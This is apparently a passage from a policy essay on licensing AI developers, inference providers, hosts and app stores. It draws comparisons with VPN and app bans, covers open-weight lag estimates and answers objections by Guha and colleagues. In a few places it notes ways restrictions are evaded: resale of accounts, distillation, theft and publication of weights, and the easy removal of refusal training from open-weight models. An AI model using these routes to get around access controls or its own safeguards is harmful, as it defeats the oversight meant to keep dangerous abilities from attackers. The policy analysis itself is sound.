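| China's VPN permits, from 2017 | VPN sellers | Prison for sellers in China, network blocking of the rest | | 53% of Instagram users still posting after the 2014 block | Good on the block, which came before the permits; poor on the permits |
| Russia's VPN filtering rule, enforced from 2019 | Ten VPN providers | Network blocking, but no offices to raid | 1 of 10 | Instagram kept 41–45% of its audience two years after its block | Fair: repeated polls, though people may hide VPN use |
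| Pakistan's and India's VPN rules, from 2022 | VPN providers | Little hold on companies abroad | No large foreign provider on Pakistan's list; four took their servers out of India | | Fair on providers, nothing reliable on users |
| App removals in Russia, 2024–2026 | Apple and Google | Apple's store in Russia; small fines for Google | Google removed at most 6 of 212 apps; Apple's rate unknown | | Good on apps, nothing on users |
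| Italy's ChatGPT ban, 2023 | OpenAI | Access to the EU market | 1 of 1 | | Good comparison between countries, but no data on ChatGPT use |
| China's chatbot registration, from 2023 | Companies offering public chatbots | Offices, staff and bank accounts in China | | Signs of ChatGPT in 22% of Chinese preprints in August 2023 | Fair for scientists, nothing for anyone else |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Anthropic | Criminal law, with the company's headquarters in reach | 1 of 1, the same night | | Strong on the shutdown, nothing on where users went |
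| Civitai's ban on models of real people, 2025 | Civitai | Payment companies | Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models | About one deleted model in ten was on Hugging Face within two months | Fair on files, nothing on users |

Companies obeyed when they had something to lose in the country. Anthropic's executives are subject to American criminal law, and OpenAI wanted to keep its customers in the rest of the European Union. The size of the threatened penalty mattered much less. India threatened VPN companies with a year in prison, and the large foreign ones removed their servers from India but kept their customers there.

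Instagram kept running elsewhere when China and Russia blocked it, as did the pornography sites that shut out visitors from some American states. People could therefore still reach Instagram with a VPN, and roughly half of the established users seem to have done so. A VPN could not give anyone access to Fable 5, because Anthropic switched it off everywhere.

Only two rows have figures for both compliance and leakage, and neither pair shows how one affects the other. Russia's compliance figure covers VPN providers, which refused to filter, while its leakage figure covers Instagram, which people used VPNs to reach. Civitai's figures count files, not people. A regulator therefore can't use these cases to estimate how far access would fall if compliance rose from, say, 50% to 90%.

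### Kraakman's conditions across the cases

Kraakman thought the law should enlist third parties only where penalties on wrongdoers fail. China has recently begun to discipline people who use VPNs, which may well deter students who fear losing a scholarship. Penalties are much less likely to deter a criminal in another country, so serious misuse of AI still meets Kraakman's condition.

A legal duty also adds little if the gatekeeper already has good reason to act. VPN companies had reason not to, because they sold evasion. AI developers are somewhere in between. Anthropic closes fraudulent accounts without being legally required to, because distillation through these accounts helps its competitors. A licence would change its behaviour less than that of a rival with weaker safeguards.

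Most of the cases fail the requirement that gatekeepers prevent misconduct regardless of the alternatives wrongdoers have. China's chatbot registration comes closest, but only because the Great Firewall keeps out most unregistered competitors. Registration would work less well in a country without such a firewall.

Kraakman was writing about lawyers and accountants, whose clients rarely become their competitors. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that traditional accounts of gatekeeping treat the people subject to it as static, when on the internet they are often gatekeepers themselves. A blogger, for instance, has to follow the blog host's terms but decides which readers' comments appear. In the AI cases, customers became resellers, users of deleted image models began hosting them, and competitors trained new models on the answers they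 had collected. Each then supplied people whom the original company could no longer block.

How hard it is to detect misconduct depends on the gatekeeper's job. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) explains Kraakman's distinction between whistleblowers, who report misconduct, bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship. Russia wanted VPN companies to be bouncers. App stores do that job easily because an app is either on Roskomnadzor's list or it isn't. A licence against dangerous uses of AI would need chaperones, because a question about a software flaw may come from a thief or from the firm that wrote the software, and often only the pattern of questions distinguishes them. The operator of a hosted model can look for such patterns because it receives every question, but an app store or a developer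 that has published its model's weights can't.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, which was serious in several of these cases. Russian shops lost traffic when they turned away VPN users, and Fable 5's lawful customers lost access to the model because of a fault in its safeguards that most of them had never heard of.

### Testing the comparison with VPNs

In some ways VPN rules make AI licensing look weaker than it would be. Starting a small VPN takes a rented server and some skill, so Russians can usually switch to a new one when an old one fails. Running Kimi K3, which anyone may download, takes at least a dozen data-centre chips. Developing a model of that class takes far more chips, so a regulator would have few companies to watch.

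VPN companies can't read most of what their customers do on the sites they visit, and many promise to keep no records. The operator of a hosted model, by contrast, has every question and answer on its own computers. This let Anthropic find Alibaba's accounts by comparing thousands of similar requests, although it found many of the accounts late.

An unlicensed VPN is also a perfect substitute for a licensed one, since both give access to the same Instagram, but an unlicensed AI model may be much worse than the model it replaces. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking skills in July 2026 and found that it performed significantly below the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Some of the tests asked models to exploit flaws in V8, the part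 of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. TechInformed reports that K3 failed to run code of its own choosing in any of 41 such tasks, while the best comparison models succeeded in 20 on average. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results show a gap in ability, not what an ordinary customer could get from either K3 or the American models.

In other ways the VPN cases make restricting access look easier than it would be for AI. VPN traffic has to pass through the censor's equipment whenever anyone uses the service, so the censor gets a new chance to block it every day. By November 2026 Russia was blocking some new servers within minutes. Someone who has copied a model's weights and has the hardware to run them can use the model offline, with no traffic to block.

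Zittrain described the same problem with file sharing twenty years ago. The newest programs had no central website that a court could shut down, and the US Supreme Court's 2005 ruling against the file-sharing company Grokster had no practical effect on how people distributed and used such software. Zittrain expected regulators to ask software developers to build in a way to recall or change programs after people had installed them. AI developers have few ways to do this. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people who hold the weights can often easily undo this training.

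The VPN figures are also a poor guide for an AI regulator, which is worried about the few people who would take the trouble to get around a restriction. Most of the Chinese students who ignored a free VPN had no strong wish for what it offered, and a government worried about mass opinion can count each of them as a success.

### Average access and a single success

Suppose 100,000 people use a model and 100 of them intend harm. A rule stops 80% of the ordinary users but only 20% of those who intend harm. The number of users falls by about 80%, to 20,060, of whom 80 intend harm. Their share of all users rises from 0.1% to about 0.4%.

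If the percentages are reversed, the rule stops 20% of the ordinary users and 80% of the 100. Total use falls by only 20.06%, but the rule stops four times as many of the people it is meant to stop. A survey of total use would make the less effective rule look better. None of the circumvention or displacement figures in the table separates dangerous users from the rest, so we can't tell from them which kind of rule a government has.

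A rule has to be more reliable when a single success is enough to cause harm. Suppose ten people are trying to get a dangerous ability, and a rule has a 90% chance of stopping each of them, independently of the others. The chance that it stops all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, the rule would need about a 99% chance of stopping each person.

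People who evade rules are seldom independent of one another. Suppose ten people each have a 10% chance of getting access. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If all ten rely on the same reseller, and the operator has a 90% chance of shutting that reseller down, the chance that anyone gets in is only 10%. On average, one person gets in either way. But if the attempts are independent and the first person to succeed also posts a copy of the weights, everyone else gets access too, and the average number of people with access rises from 1 to about 6.5.

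A person with access must still carry out an attack, which may fail. If, for illustration, each person with the model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, ten such people would have about a 40% chance of causing at least one. A rule that stopped nine of them would cut that to about 5%. A licence that one of the ten would probably evade could therefore still be well worth having if the steps after access are hard.

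Average access matters most when each user adds a little harm, as with fake nude images and phishing emails. A rule that halved the number of people making them would prevent roughly half the damage, unless the heaviest users all remained. A single success in getting around the rule matters most when one person can do enormous harm, as with a pathogen, or can pass the ability on. Publishing stolen weights matters for the second reason, even if the model is only good for phishing, because every later user depends on that one act. Hacking can fall into either group. A gang that robs one bank does limited damage, but if it publishes its tool, others can rob more banks.

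### Which companies to license

Nobody has tried the possible designs side by side, so any ranking is a judgement from cases that differ in many other ways. The ranking here is based on how much of a dangerous ability would still reach the people a licence is meant to stop.

A licence for frontier developers would leak least, as long as their models stay hosted. It could still leak through resale, distillation and theft of the weights. The developer can close a reseller's account after finding it, but can't take back what a competitor has already learned from the model's answers.

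Large inference providers come next, as the best remaining point of control over an open-weight model too big for a home computer. Users would get around the licence by turning to providers abroad, renting chips to run the model themselves, or using smaller models as those improve.

Licensing model hosts would leak much more, because a serious user needs to find only one copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that sharing weights is irreversible, but it still describes removal from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. This fits what happened after Civitai's ban, when people had to know where the archive was.

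App stores would probably be less effective than hosts at restricting access to AI, because people can reach a chatbot through a browser, as many in Italy still could after DeepSeek's app disappeared from app stores there.

Requiring users to hold permits would leak most. The people the state is worried about would not apply for one, and the state would have to catch them using a model on their own machines. Pakistan's free registration for VPN users drew more than 30,000 entries, presumably from people and businesses with little to hide. The operator of a hosted model, however, can check users' identities and refuse anyone who fails. That check belongs among the conditions of the developer's licence.

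This order holds for a new, hosted model. Once a developer has published the weights, licensing that developer does almost nothing to restrict access, and inference providers move to the top of the order.

### How much delay a licence can buy

Even if a licence kept a hosted model from every dangerous user, they would get much the same ability once an open-weight model caught up. The licence could therefore delay them by at most the open-weight lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well.

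Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates of the lag. In May 2026, Anthropic's Amodei gave a longer estimate for China's lag behind the United States in the most dangerous hacking skills, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
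| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Amodei in Axios, May 2026 | China's most dangerous hacking skills | 6–12 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI based its estimate on 70 short hacking tasks and attacks on simulated company networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the 20-hour network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few networks, and warns that its set-up probably underrates open-weight models slightly. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

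Half a year is a reasonable guess at the current limit on the delay for hacking, though the most difficult attacks may take longer. AISI's figures don't show whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking skill that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. K3's failure on the Chrome tasks suggests that at least one had not done so by July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models, though probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it was released. People who can't rent hardware may have to wait even longer, until a model that runs on a gaming computer catches up.

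The lag also depends on the licence. Open-weight developers learn partly from hosted models, so a model that the public can't query is harder to copy. Holding it back might lengthen the gap, though nobody has estimated by how much. But a government that reviews only closed models does nothing about the open-weight models that set the limit. The White House's voluntary framework leaves out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 was already winning praise in Silicon Valley while officials were still debating how to release Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

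Delay is useful only if defenders use it well. AISI calls the lag "preparation time" for defenders who have the best closed models. They need those models to find flaws before attackers do, which is a reason to approve security teams before the general public and a drawback of withdrawing a model from everybody. They also need to get repairs onto people's computers. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published those fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Half a year's warning therefore does little to protect a company that takes a year to update its machines.

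### The objections of Guha and colleagues

Even a well-targeted licence needs an agency that can run it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) doubt that an agency could, and they also question whether AI models are the right target. In a widely reported 2023 exercise at MIT, chatbots pointed students without scientific training towards pandemic viruses within an hour. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar information on Wikipedia, and they suggest controlling laboratories and raw materials instead of models. They compare the alarm over chatbots to the panic over home-made organisms in 2010, which faded.

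The Wikipedia comparison was fair for the chatbots of 2023, but it is a poor guide to models that attack simulated company networks on their own. The advice about laboratories does not apply to hacking, which needs no laboratory. It still looks right for pathogens, though more as a supplement to a licence than a replacement for one. Tighter control of materials would lower the 5% in the example above, and would also hinder people who had evaded the licence.

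Their objection about standards is harder to answer. Crash tests work because they imitate real crashes, but a general model is "taskless", and its developer doesn't know everything that people will do with it. A regulator could hardly certify such a model as safe for all purposes. The regulator could instead test for a few dangerous abilities, as AISI and CAISI already do for hacking, and leave the rest to other laws. These tests may miss an ability that better prompting would bring out. Guha and colleagues suggest trying out new products under a regulator's supervision before any licensing law takes effect, which would show how often the tests miss something.

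Developers change their models frequently, so the agency must decide when an update needs a new licence. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, has explored a partial solution in which a company describes its planned changes in advance and the original approval covers them. The approval doesn't extend to use on a different group of patients. An AI agency could similarly let a developer update a model as long as its scores on tests for dangerous capabilities stayed below a set level. Repairs to safeguards would need an exception, since a company shouldn't have to wait for permission to fix a jailbreak.

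Guha and colleagues also doubt that the government could hire and keep enough technical staff. The FDA's reviews of new drugs took 2.8 years around 1990, and its median review of a standard new drug took 10.1 months in 2018. Both are longer than the open-weight lag for hacking, so if an AI agency took as long, an equivalent model would be free to download before it decided. The tests themselves can be quick. The two governments' testers assessed K3 within days, and OpenAI waited about 12 days for GPT-5.6. But an agency with hundreds of applications, rather than a single model, would need a much larger staff or a strict limit on which models need a licence.

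A licensing threshold based on computing power would miss many capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, which it labels speculative. Both are below the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error, although by these estimates K2.5 used less than a tenth of the computing. This supports Guha and colleagues' prediction that smaller models would keep catching up and make such limits meaningless. A better rule would also cover any model that shows dangerous abilities in testing, whatever its size, but somebody would then have to test models whose developers never applied for a licence.

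Evasion abroad is the hardest objection to answer. Guha and colleagues point out that governments found it so hard to stop exports of software, such as facial recognition, that they turned to controlling the hardware it runs on, and some chip companies then altered their products to stay outside the rules. The same could happen with AI. For now, chip controls limit who can run a model as large as K3, but a licensing country can't close a foreign provider. Similar licences in allied countries would reduce evasion but not end it, so the most a licensing country can promise is a delay.

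Licences can also protect large companies from new competitors. Guha and colleagues cite a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.1 billion. An AI licence needn't cost anything like that if it covers only developers who already spend $1 billion on AI, as the heavier duties in the FRONTIER Act do. But exempting everybody else brings back the problem of small, capable models, and OpenAI was relatively obscure before ChatGPT. A government therefore has to either put some burden on newcomers or accept that some of their powerful models will escape the licence. In 2026 the administration worried more about the burden. Trump withdrew a stronger draft of the June order on AI, saying he didn't want to get in the way of American leadership, according to a paper from the Hoover Institution.

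Finally, the companies that hold licences may come to control the agency that grants them. Research that Guha and colleagues cite links lobbying by doctors' groups to a higher probability that a state will license health occupations. Some of the leading AI companies have asked for licensing, and they employ many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. Published standards, rules against staff moving straight from the agency to a licensee, and a right for rejected applicants to go to court would help. Keeping the standards secret, as the administration has done since August 2026, makes that control harder to spot.
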